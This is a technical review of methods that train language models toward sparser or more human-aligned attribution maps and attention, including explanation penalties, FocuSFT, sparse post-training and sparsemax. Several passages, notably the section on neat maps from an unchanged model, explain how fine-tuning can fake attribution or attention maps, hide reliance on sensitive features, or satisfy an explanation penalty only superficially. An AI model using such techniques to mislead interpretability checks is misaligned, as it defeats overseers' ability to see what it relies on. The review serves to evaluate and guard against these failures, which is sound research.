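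This penalty makes a map more plausible, but not necessarily more concentrated. Suppose people marked two of eight words. A map spread evenly over all eight has a penalty of 1.39. A map with 0.98 on one marked word and the rest spread evenly over the others has a higher penalty, 2.25, because the second marked word gets almost no weight. If the first word alone is enough to get the right answer, the penalty pushes the model away from a good solution.

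### Rewarding sparsity

When nobody has marked any words, the penalty can simply favour maps with few high scores. The usual candidates are the sum of absolute scores (the L1 norm), the entropy of the shares, and the Gini coefficient with a minus sign:

$$\Omega_{L1} = \sum_i |s_i|, \qquad \Omega_H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \Omega_G = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \big||s_i| - |s_j|\big|}{n \sum_i |s_i|} = -2G .$$

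The Gini coefficient $G$ is 0 for an even map and $1 - 1/n$ when one of $n$ words has everything. These penalties favour very different maps:

| Scores of four words | L1 norm | Normalised entropy | Gini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The L1 penalty is equal for the first two maps and lower for the third, which could come from a model that answers from parametric knowledge and barely uses the prompt. L1 has no effect when applied to shares instead of raw scores, because shares always add up to 1. Penalties based on entropy or Gini are lowest for the first map, but they don't depend on the overall size of the scores, so they can't detect a model that has stopped using the prompt either.

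Erion and colleagues tested the Gini penalty by training small networks on the medical records of only 100 patients to predict ten-year survival, and repeated this 200 times. The networks with the Gini penalty were sparser and more accurate than those with the usual penalties on weights. An L1 penalty on plain gradients did poorly on both measures. One likely reason is saturation, which can make a plain gradient small even for influential features.

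The Gini penalty in that experiment used each feature's average importance over all patients. Averaging makes sense for a table, where the "age" column means age for every patient. In text, the word at a given position changes from prompt to prompt, so the penalty has to apply to each map separately.

### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use the map without penalising it directly. In each training step, they rank the inputs by gradient and mask the $k$ lowest to get a second version of the input, $\tilde{X}$. For text, they overwrite each low-ranked word with the preceding high-ranked one. The network then has to give similar predictions for both versions:

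$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(X)\, \Vert\, f_\theta(\tilde{X})\big).$$

The second term penalizes changes in the model's output when low-ranked words are removed, so it acts on the model's behaviour. Its weakness is that gradients can rank important words low. If a document states a fact twice and the answer is saturated, both mentions may have tiny gradients, and training would then teach the model not to rely on the evidence.

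The text experiments used an LSTM, and the results for gradient maps were:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness (higher is better): ordinary, guided, random map | Sufficiency (lower is better): ordinary, guided, random map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.200, 0.240, 0.056 | 0.042, 0.013, 0.294 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.007, 0.008, 0.001 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.003 |
| e-SNLI (logical inference) | 0.117, 0.126, 0.058 | 0.420, 0.387, 0.366 |

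The improvement is clear only for film reviews. On the other two datasets, keeping random words preserved the prediction better than keeping the words that either model's map ranked highest. The table also compares deletion scores across two models, and Edin and colleagues showed that such comparisons are unreliable. The guided model has an advantage in these tests because its training, unlike the ordinary model's, included texts with missing words.

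Transformers were tested only on artificial time series, where the method hardly helped. With integrated gradients, the precision of their maps exceeded that of random maps by 0.061 after ordinary training and by 0.044 after guided training.

### One training step and its cost

Saliency-guided training uses gradients only to choose which words to mask. A penalty on the scores themselves is harder to train, because the scores are already gradients and the optimiser needs to know how they depend on the weights. A step with a gradient-based map goes like this:

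1. Run the model forward and compute the task loss.
2. Run backwards from the explained output to the input embeddings. This gives the gradients $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f$. Keep every intermediate result of this pass.
3. Convert the gradients into scores and compute $\Omega$.
4. Run backwards from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\Omega$ to the weights, through both of the earlier passes, and update the weights.

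The last step involves a gradient of a gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \Omega = \sum_i \frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial g_i}\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial \theta} .$$

Suppose a model computes $z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where both inputs are 1, both weights start at 1, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The probability of the right answer is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, so the task loss has a gradient of −0.12 for each weight. The attribution score of $x_2$ is $\partial z/\partial x_2 = w_2$. With $\Omega = w_2^2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty $\lambda\Omega$ adds $0.5 \times 2 w_2 = 1$ to the gradient for $w_2$ and nothing to the gradient for $w_1$. After one step at a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ rises to 1.01 and $w_2$ falls to 0.91. As training continues, the model relies more on $x_1$ and less on $x_2$.

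In a model with 7 billion weights and a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 dimensions each, the second derivatives in the formula would fill a table of about 29 quadrillion numbers. Training with the penalty doesn't require building this table, because automatic differentiation computes the sum in the formula without storing its terms. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that such training also doesn't need the full matrix of second derivatives for all the weights.

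If a forward pass takes one unit of compute and an ordinary backward pass takes two, a normal step takes three. By a rough count, the penalised step takes about six, with one for the forward pass, one for the input gradients and four for going back through both. Memory use also rises because the intermediate results of two passes have to be kept. Fast attention software often doesn't support the second derivatives this step needs. LoRA doesn't avoid the extra passes, because they still run through all the frozen layers.

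Better attribution methods multiply the cost. Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradients per map, and Erion and colleagues cite a case in which training with it took up to 30 times as long. Their own method, expected gradients, replaces the fixed baseline with a random training example $x'$ and the path with a random point $\alpha$ on it:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\, \alpha}\Big[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\Big].$$

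A single random draw per training step was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. More draws quickly increase computation and memory use. For an image network, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that expected gradients with 32 reference examples took about 130 times as much computation and about 3.5 times as much GPU memory as the method it proposes.

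For generative models, response length is the larger problem. If each of 200 response tokens needs its own map, step 2 takes 200 backward passes. Computing one map for the summed log-probability, or maps for a few randomly chosen tokens, would take fewer passes, but the choice can change the map. *DECSELFMASK* (2026) found that the choice mattered even for short labels of several tokens, where the middle tokens gave more stable results than the first or last.

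### Did the penalty change what the classifier used?

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) ran the most careful test of these penalties in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a text encoder for long documents, to classify the sentiment of short film-review snippets (SST-2). The penalty was the mean absolute difference between the model's map and people's ratings of which words carried sentiment. They applied it to three kinds of map: attention in the top layer, attention rollout, and gradient times input. They then tested the classifiers on longer film reviews and on Yelp and Amazon reviews, with 15 random seeds for each setting.

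They also computed maps with methods that were not used in training. One of these, DecompX, follows each token's contribution through all the layers. If a penalty really made a classifier rely more on the marked words, the DecompX maps should show it too.

Joint training minimised the sum of the two losses, and the researchers chose its settings by classification performance. Constrained training had to bring the penalty close to its lowest achievable value. The agreement scores in the table are AUC values, where 50 means marked words rank no higher than other words and 100 means they all rank above the others.

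| Training | Agreement of the penalised map, before and after | Agreement of DecompX | F1, SST-2 | F1, Movies | F1, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Joint, attention | 35.6, 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Joint, rollout | 27.9, 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 50.7, 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Constrained, attention | 35.6, 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
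| Constrained, rollout | 27.9, 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 50.7, 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 83.4 |

(Movies and IMDB are sets of longer film reviews. F1 is a classification score, with 100 the best.)

With the joint attention penalty, the attention map became far more plausible, but the DecompX score hardly changed. The top layer had learned to attend to the marked words, while the lower layers, which the penalty didn't reach, behaved as before. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss. The score from ALTI, another independent method, rose a little, from 59.0 to 64.5, so the penalty may have had some effect beyond the attention map.

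The joint penalties on rollout and gradient times input barely changed even the maps they penalized. These maps draw on all the layers, so the penalties are harder to satisfy superficially, and the settings that did satisfy them hurt classification. DecompX agreed much more with the marks only after constrained training on such maps, and the resulting classifiers did worse on every dataset.

Relying on the marked words can't explain the better results on new data. The classifier with the joint attention penalty gained about two points on Movies without relying more on those words, while the classifiers that did rely on them lost accuracy. Across individual runs, agreement with the marks didn't predict performance on new data either. Much of the average gain came from fewer runs generalising badly. The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs, at only about 1.6 standard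 errors on Movies.

The study covers one encoder and one task, and it measures agreement with people, not sparsity. A later paper, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), suggests that the mixed results are not limited to that encoder. Kamp and colleagues trained four small models on six tasks with a penalty for attention that did not match the marked words. The penalty helped BERT classify arguments on unfamiliar topics, but the gains were inconsistent across tasks and models.

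### What researchers have tried on generative models

Kamp and colleagues tested two models that predict text from left to right like a chat model, Pythia and GPT-Neo, but used them as classifiers, and both had fewer than 200 million parameters. Researchers also still often test on hate-speech classifiers. For example, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) adds a loss for agreement with human marks and evaluates it with integrated gradients.

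Work on larger generative models has mostly used attribution without penalizing the map. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) identified an influential word in each input, wrote explanations naming that word, and fine-tuned Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on them. This trains how the model explains its answers, but the loss has no term for the attribution map. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) used attribution scores in reinforcement learning for Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, and gave the 40 percent of response tokens with the highest scores 1.5 times the weight of the rest. This changes how much the model learns from each response token, but doesn't specify which prompt words it should use. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) still lists more faithful token-importance signals for alignment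 training as a direction for future work.

None of these experiments penalises the spread of the attribution map over the prompt while a large model learns to write free text, so it is not yet known whether such a penalty would work in that setting.

### Making an answer and its explanation use the same words

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to optimising maps in a chat model. A model's explanation of its answer may depend on different prompt words than the answer did. Admoni and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters to reduce that mismatch on multiple-choice questions.

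The model answers a question and then writes five explanations. An attribution method scores the prompt words once for the answer and once for each explanation. The explanation whose word ranking correlates best with the answer's becomes the preferred response, and the one with the worst correlation becomes the rejected response. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. All the attribution happens before training, so no step needs a gradient of a gradient.

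For the 8B model on commonsense questions, with LIME as the attribution method, DPO raised the average rank correlation from 0.182 to 0.206 and the correlation for the worst of the five explanations from 0.050 to 0.079. These gains are modest, and with a Qwen model they were close to zero (from 0.1083 to 0.1087 for the worst explanation). Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percent in any of the main tests.

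Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred explanations alone lowered the average correlation to 0.107. This is direct evidence that SFT can worsen attribution even when every training example was selected for good attribution. A plausible reason is that SFT teaches the model to reproduce the wording of an explanation, while the attribution scores were for the model that originally wrote it.

The gains also appeared mostly when the model was measured with the attribution method used to train it. A model trained with LIME improved little when measured with integrated gradients, and vice versa. The two methods chose the same best explanation out of five in about 20 percent of cases, which is the rate expected from random choice, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate.

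They trained only on rank correlation, but cosine similarity improved too, so they argue that the training didn't just exploit quirks of one method. But both measures used the same attribution scores, so exploiting a quirk of LIME could improve both. A better test would be to remove the words that supposedly matter to both the answer and the explanation, and check whether both become less probable.

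Consistency is also a different goal from sparsity. If the answer and its explanation both have shares of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23 on the same four words, their rank correlation is a perfect 1, but both maps are spread almost evenly, with a normalised entropy above 0.99. If the answer has shares of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and the explanation has them in reverse order, both maps are concentrated, with a normalised entropy of 0.30, but their rank correlation is −1. A developer who wants both properties has to train and test for each.

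### A neat map from an unchanged model

The attention penalty in Ferreira and colleagues' study made the map look better by accident, but Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) manipulated maps deliberately in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They fine-tuned image classifiers with the same kind of objective as above, a task loss plus a weighted penalty on the map, but their penalties favoured false maps, such as ones that highlight the frame of every picture. Accuracy fell by only about 1 to 2 percent. In a classifier of personal income, they removed race and sex from the map with essentially no change in accuracy. Training against one attribution method often distorted the maps of others too, so two methods that agree can both be wrong.

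Wang and colleagues did something similar with BERT classifiers. They trained a small second network to have large gradients on a chosen word but nearly uniform predictions, and merged it with the original model. The merged model gave the same prediction as the original for 99 percent of sentiment examples and 98 percent of inference examples. In the sentiment task, the first word had the highest gradient score in 8.3 percent of inputs before merging and 99.5 percent after.

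This is possible because a function can be steep without changing much. The term 0.01 sin(10,000*x*) never moves the output by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 100. In integrated gradients, the positive and negative slopes mostly cancel, and the same manipulation raised the first word's rate only from 2.2 to 2.8 percent. But the rate rose to 47.8 percent when Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients.

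A model can reduce a penalty on the gradients of irrelevant words by saturating its response to those words, even if it relies on them more. Suppose an irrelevant word adds tanh(*x*) to a logit, with *x* = 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. Its gradient is 0.42, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.76. If training steepens the function to tanh(10*x*), the gradient at *x* = 1 drops to less than a millionth, which shrinks the penalty too. But removing the word now lowers the logit by 1.00, so the model relies on it more than before.

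Attention maps are no safer. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) manipulated attention through training, and people found the resulting maps believable.

Attribution penalties can still be useful despite these results, but a good score on the penalised map is not evidence that the penalty worked. An ablation test is better evidence because it measures effects on the output directly. In the digit experiment, the penalised network passed a test of this kind. It still recognised the digits when the grey patches became random, so it can't have been relying much on the patches.

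The ablation check for comparing two checkpoints works just as well for comparing language models trained with and without the penalty. The penalty has worked if replacing the irrelevant passages changes the output less than it does in the unpenalised model, while replacing the evidence still changes it. If only the map has changed, the model has learned to satisfy the penalty without relying less on the irrelevant passages. The test should use replacements that the model didn't see in training, especially after saliency-guided training, which may have taught it to ignore only one kind of masking.

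### When a spread-out map is correct

If a user asks how many of twelve invoices are overdue, each invoice can change the answer by one, so a faithful map gives all twelve similar scores and its normalised entropy over invoices is close to 1. To satisfy a strong sparsity penalty, the model must either skip some invoices and miscount, or read them all and produce a map that doesn't show this. The same problem arises when the model summarises a long report. Penalising each sentence's map would be less harmful than penalising the summed map, but the problem remains when a single sentence summarises a whole chapter.

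The right amount of sparsity also varies between simpler tasks. In the datasets of Kamp and colleagues, relevant tokens make up 46 percent of the text in sentiment classification, 19 percent in hate-speech detection, and 1 percent in a task about grammatical phrases. In a text of 100 tokens, a map spread evenly over the relevant tokens would have a normalised entropy of 0.83 for sentiment classification and 0 for the grammatical task, so no single target suits both.

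Sometimes spreading the attribution improves a model. Erion and colleagues used gene activity to predict how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, and added a penalty that favoured similar attribution scores for genes that work together. The model's attribution spread over related genes instead of concentrating on one from each group, and its predictions improved significantly. The gain disappeared when the penalty used a randomly shuffled gene network. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) suggests penalising the largest score when a system shouldn't depend too much on any one sensor, since an attacker might tamper with it.

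When the relevant passages are known, it is safer to penalise only the share of attribution that falls outside them:

$$\Omega_E = 1 - \sum_{i \in E} p_i .$$

If $E$ contains all twelve invoices, a map spread evenly over them has no penalty. A map for another question that puts all its attribution on one relevant sentence has no penalty either. The formula still uses shares, so training should leave out examples where the raw scores are close to zero. Otherwise, the penalty would mostly rearrange noise.

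## Training attention to concentrate on relevant tokens

Two recent methods change the attention that feeds into the model's computation, rather than penalizing an attribution map of the finished computation. FocuSFT tries to shift attention from the first few tokens to the content of a long context during SFT, and sparse post-training switches off most attention connections. Both change attention a great deal, but neither has yet come with measurements of how it changes attribution over the input words.

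### Why fine-tuning might preserve diluted attention

Pei and colleagues developed FocuSFT because they think SFT on long examples trains the model with diluted attention and so preserves the dilution. The response positions give much of their attention to a sink and little to the relevant passage, so the vectors that predict the response contain little information from that passage. The gradient is computed from the same vectors, so it hardly teaches the model to attend to the passage, and the next training step starts with the same diluted attention. In their account, longer examples make the dilution worse because more distractors compete for the attention that doesn't go to the sink.

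A weak gradient can still point in the right direction, though, so the argument shows only that learning should be slow. The main behavioural evidence is that standard SFT scored essentially no better than the pretrained model on BABILong, a benchmark that hides the few sentences needed for an answer in long irrelevant text. But the training data were 3,000 transcripts of an assistant using tools, which may not teach that skill. Without attention measurements from the pretrained model, we also can't tell whether SFT preserved that model's diluted attention.

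### One step of FocuSFT

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and examples of up to 4,096 tokens. A training step goes like this:

1. Attach new LoRA adapters, starting at zero, to the feedforward blocks of the last ten of the model's 28 layers.
2. Freeze the main weights $\theta$ and take two gradient steps on the adapter weights $\phi$, to make the example response more probable:

$$\phi^{(k+1)} = \phi^{(k)} - \eta\, \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi^{(k)}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = -\sum_{i \in R} \log p_{\theta,\phi}(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

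3. With the adapters still in place, compute the same loss again and update only $\theta$.
4. Discard the adapters.

Here $R$ is the set of response positions. Step 2 is the inner loop and step 3 is the outer loop. The finished model has no adapters and takes no extra compute to run. Step 3 treats $\phi^{(2)}$ as a constant when computing the gradient, although it depends on $\theta$. This shortcut avoids the gradient of a gradient that makes attribution penalties compute-intensive.

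Pei and colleagues describe the adapters as a temporary memory of the context that directs attention to the relevant parts. The adapters can do this only indirectly, by changing the vectors that later layers use to compute queries and keys. An adapter in layer 19 first affects attention in layer 20, so within a step the adapters can change attention in at most nine layers.

The settings matter a lot. Accuracy peaked with adapters in 35 percent of the layers. Adding a third inner step made the results much worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on the current example.

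### Two-way attention over the context

FocuSFT also changes the attention mask during training. If $C$ is the set of context positions, the number added to the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i, j \in C, \\ 0 & \text{if } i \in R \text{ and } j \le i, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A value of $-\infty$ gives a weight of zero. Context tokens can therefore attend to later context tokens as well as earlier ones, while response tokens still see only what precedes them. With three context tokens followed by two response tokens, the number of positions that can attend to each token is:

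| Mask | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-way over the context | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The first token is no longer the only one visible from every position, which removes one of the causes of attention sinks. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some theory for this in networks that consist only of attention layers. With a causal mask, the first token's share of every position's mixture approaches 1 as layers are added. If all positions can attend to the first $K$ tokens, the combined share of those $K$ tokens approaches 1, and each keeps a share above some minimum. In the earlier example with three tokens, two layers and even attention, the first token had a share of 0.61 and the second 0.28. If the first two tokens can attend to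 each other, both have 0.44.

The model generates text with the ordinary causal mask, which differs from the mask used in training. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) avoids this mismatch by lightly fine-tuning models to use two-way attention over the prompt at inference too.

In conversations with several turns, the formula may also leak later tool outputs into earlier responses. The context includes tool outputs that arrive after the assistant's first response. If the code follows the formula exactly, the system prompt can attend to those outputs, and information from them can reach the first response through the system prompt. The model would then have indirect access to a tool call's result while learning to write the call. Restricting two-way attention to the context that precedes each response would prevent this.

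### What improved

Pei and colleagues tested the adapters and the mask separately and together. The BABILong accuracies at four context lengths were:

| Training | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SFT | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way mask only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary adapters only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

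Most of the gain comes from the adapters. The mask alone lowered accuracy, and adding it to the adapters raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 3.8 points. The scores look like percentages of about 500 questions per length, so the difference between two models would have a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points. The adapters' effect at 4K is far larger than that, but the mask's extra benefit could be noise. The hyperparameters list a single random seed.

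At 4K, the gains were largest on questions that require combining facts. Accuracy rose from 51 to 77 percent on questions with two supporting facts and from 53 to 84 percent on questions about the order of events. On single-fact questions it rose from 78 to 84 percent at 4K but fell from 57 to 52 percent at 16K.

On another benchmark, RULER, the clearest improvement was in finding the most common words in a 16K-token text, where the score rose from 72.9 to 81.1 percent. Counting words requires using the whole text, so a faithful attribution map of a correct answer should be spread out. This result suggests that FocuSFT helps models use more of a long context, which is different from concentrating on a few tokens. The average score on four sets of questions about real documents rose less, from 15.0 to 17.4.

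Training took 1.71 times as long as standard SFT, or 49 minutes instead of 28 on eight GPUs. The two inner steps add less time than two standard training steps would, partly because their backward passes only have to reach the last ten layers.

### Where the attention went

To explain these gains, Pei and colleagues compared attention after standard SFT and after FocuSFT. They averaged the attention of response positions over all 28 layers:

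| Tokens receiving attention | Standard SFT | FocuSFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First five tokens | 30.1% | 0.06% |
| System and user prompts | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Tool outputs | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Everything else, by subtraction | 56.4% | 58.6% |

The context's share tripled from 13.5 to 41.4 percent (the rows add up to slightly less because of rounding). But all these figures come from a single conversation, and the FocuSFT column describes attention under the two-way training mask, not the causal mask that the model uses to generate text. Pei and colleagues state that attention stays more focused on content under the causal mask, but they report no measurements of this.

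The mask is probably the main reason the sink disappears. The temporary adapters can't reach attention in the first 19 layers, and if those layers had kept their sink, the average would still be around 20 percent. But the mask contributes little to accuracy. The model trained with adapters and a causal mask got most of the improvement, so its attention would be the most useful measurement, but it is missing. If that model still has a strong sink, removing the sink can't explain the better scores.

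It's also possible that the sink only moved. When Gu and colleagues pretrained small models with two-way attention over the first five tokens, the sink could appear on any of the five. In FocuSFT the two-way context can be thousands of tokens long, but the sink measure covers only the first five tokens. A new sink at position 40 would therefore count as attention to the system prompt, where most of the gain occurred. Listing the individual tokens with the highest attention would show whether this happened.

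Even if the attention did go to content, it probably became more spread out. Suppose a head reading 1,000 tokens gives 0.70 of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the others, so that 100 relevant tokens share 0.03. If training removes the sink at the first token and gives the relevant tokens 0.50, with the other half spread over the remaining 900 tokens, the normalised entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.93. Attention dilution falls sharply even though attention becomes less concentrated. Pei and colleagues describe a change from attention concentrated by position to attention distributed over content.

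### Has the inner loop already learned the answer?

In the outer loop, the model predicts a response that the adapters have just learned to predict. The adapters may have stored something about the context, as Pei and colleagues suggest, or they may have started to memorise the response. Either would lower the loss. If they memorised the response, there would be less pressure on the main weights to use the context in step 3.

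The inner loop also changes which tokens contribute most to the outer gradient. If the adapters raise a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.80, the factor $1-p$ in its gradient falls from 0.70 to 0.20. A token that stays at 0.10 keeps a factor of 0.90. The main weights are therefore trained mostly on tokens that the adapters couldn't fit in two steps. This might improve training, regardless of its effect on attention, by keeping the main weights from fitting the quirks of each example.

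A simple control would be to run the inner loop with the right response but an unrelated context, then restore the real context for the outer loop. If the accuracy gain remained, the adapters wouldn't need to store the context to produce it. Another control would be to keep standard SFT but give less weight to tokens that are easy to fit.

FocuSFT is a promising way to train models for long contexts, but the explanation for why it works still needs testing. Pei and colleagues did not compute attribution maps. Ablating the supporting facts and the filler text separately in BABILong questions would show whether a model trained with FocuSFT depends more on the supporting facts than one trained with standard SFT. This would take little extra work because the benchmark already marks those facts.

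### Switching off attention connections

Sparse post-training puts direct pressure on the number of attention connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every connection from a position $i$ to a position $j$. The gate is 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the model draws it at random with a probability that depends on the query and key:

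$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \Big[A \odot \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)\Big] V .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. A closed gate sets a weight to exactly zero, whereas penalising ordinary softmax weights would only make them small, and information could still flow through them.

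The gates separate tokens much more sharply than softmax does. In GPT-2, the keys have 64 dimensions, so softmax divides the product $q^\top k$ by 8. If two tokens have products of 5 and −5, softmax gives the first only 3.5 times the weight of the second, but the first token's gate is open 99.3 percent of the time and the second's 0.7 percent.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, as long as the model predicts text about as well as before:

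$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i,j} \sigma\big(q_i^\top k_j\big)_\ell \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau .$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $\ell$ indexes the layers (with a sum over their heads), and $\tau$ is a target slightly above the original model's loss. Training minimises the number of open gates plus $\lambda(\text{CE} - \tau)$ while adjusting $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ when the loss is above the target, so that prediction takes priority, and lowers it when the loss is below the target, so that more gates close. This avoids having to choose a fixed penalty weight, which is difficult. Random gates have no ordinary gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation (the Gumbel-softmax trick).

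The results were:

| Model | Text length | Original loss | Target loss | Open connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of their targets. A rise in loss of 0.02 makes the correct next token about 2 percent less probable on (geometric) average, and a rise of 0.04 about 4 percent. The method therefore reduces performance slightly, but OLMo's benchmark scores stayed close to the original model's. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on a single GPU.

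A preliminary test with Llama 3.2 1B suggests that the method also works with longer texts. With a context window of 8,192 tokens and about 0.4 percent of connections open, the sparse model found a planted fact in 91.9 percent of cases, compared with 91.8 percent for a dense model fine-tuned on the same data.

The gates also made sinks largely unnecessary. Draye and colleagues don't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, so a head can close all its gates when no token is relevant. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the start marker was close to zero from the sixth layer on.

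### Simpler circuits

Draye and colleagues wanted to make circuits easier to find. A circuit is the set of model components, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that produce a particular behaviour. To find one, the researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time and measured the effect on the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. They then counted how many of the highest-ranked components were needed to preserve 90 percent of that difference.

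On a task where GPT-2 had to repeat a string of letters, the sparse model needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

In another test, the researchers traced how internal features of GPT-2 influence each other. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions than the original model to account for 90 percent of the influence along an average link between two features. With the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

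But the sparse model's circuits differ from the original's. Only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The overlap between individual attention connections was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because the method is meant to reorganise the computation. An explanation of the sparse model therefore can't be used to explain the original, so a developer who wants the clearer circuits has to deploy the sparse model.

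*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. This limitation matters less to a developer who plans to fine-tune anyway. So far, Draye and colleagues have trained only on general text and leave combining the method with SFT to future work. The natural way to combine them would be to replace CE in the constraint with the loss on the example responses.

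*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses a related method to simplify the circuit of one chosen behaviour. It repeatedly removes the least important connections between components and trains a LoRA adapter to restore the original model's outputs. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best existing search method in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The circuits of other behaviours did not shrink.

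For comparison, Senthil Kumar also ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. In 23 of the 32 combinations, the effective number of connections that carried the attribution fell, to 0.76 of its initial value. The measure covers internal connections rather than input words, but it is evidence that SFT can concentrate attribution as well as spread it. Senthil Kumar cites another study in which reinforcement learning had the opposite effect.

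### The older route: sparsemax and entmax

Researchers had already found a way to get exact zeros by replacing the softmax function itself. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced sparsemax, which turns the scores $z$ into the closest list of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p} \lVert p - z \rVert^2 .$$

For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the highest score exceeds every other score by at least 1, sparsemax gives that token all the weight.

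*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) showed that softmax and sparsemax belong to a family of functions called entmax. Both maximise $p^\top z$ plus a term that rewards even weights, and they differ only in that term. A parameter $\alpha$ selects the function, with softmax at 1 and sparsemax at 2. Values in between give some exact zeros but cut off tokens less abruptly than sparsemax.

Unlike the gates of sparse post-training, these functions always assign weights that sum to 1, so they can't switch off a head. They also add no sparsity reward to the loss, and the number of zero weights depends on the scores the model learns.

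### Does sparse attention mean sparse attribution?

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) objects that sparse attention selects internal vectors rather than input words, and each vector may already mix information from many words. The paper tests this with small classifiers for film reviews and news topics, some based on a two-layer transformer and others on a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions.

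They first measured how evenly the input words influence each internal vector. With sparsemax, the normalised entropy of this influence was between 0.46 and 0.72 in the transformers and between 0.68 and 0.91 in the BiLSTMs. A typical vector therefore depended on many words. Softmax gave similar or slightly higher values in most cases.

They then compared attention with gradient-based importance scores. The table gives the rank correlations for the transformers, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

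| Dataset | Attention and input words: softmax, sparsemax | Attention and internal vectors: softmax, sparsemax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.67, 0.44 | 0.76, 0.92 |
| 20News (topics) | 0.54, 0.47 | 0.62, 0.76 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.89, 0.88 |

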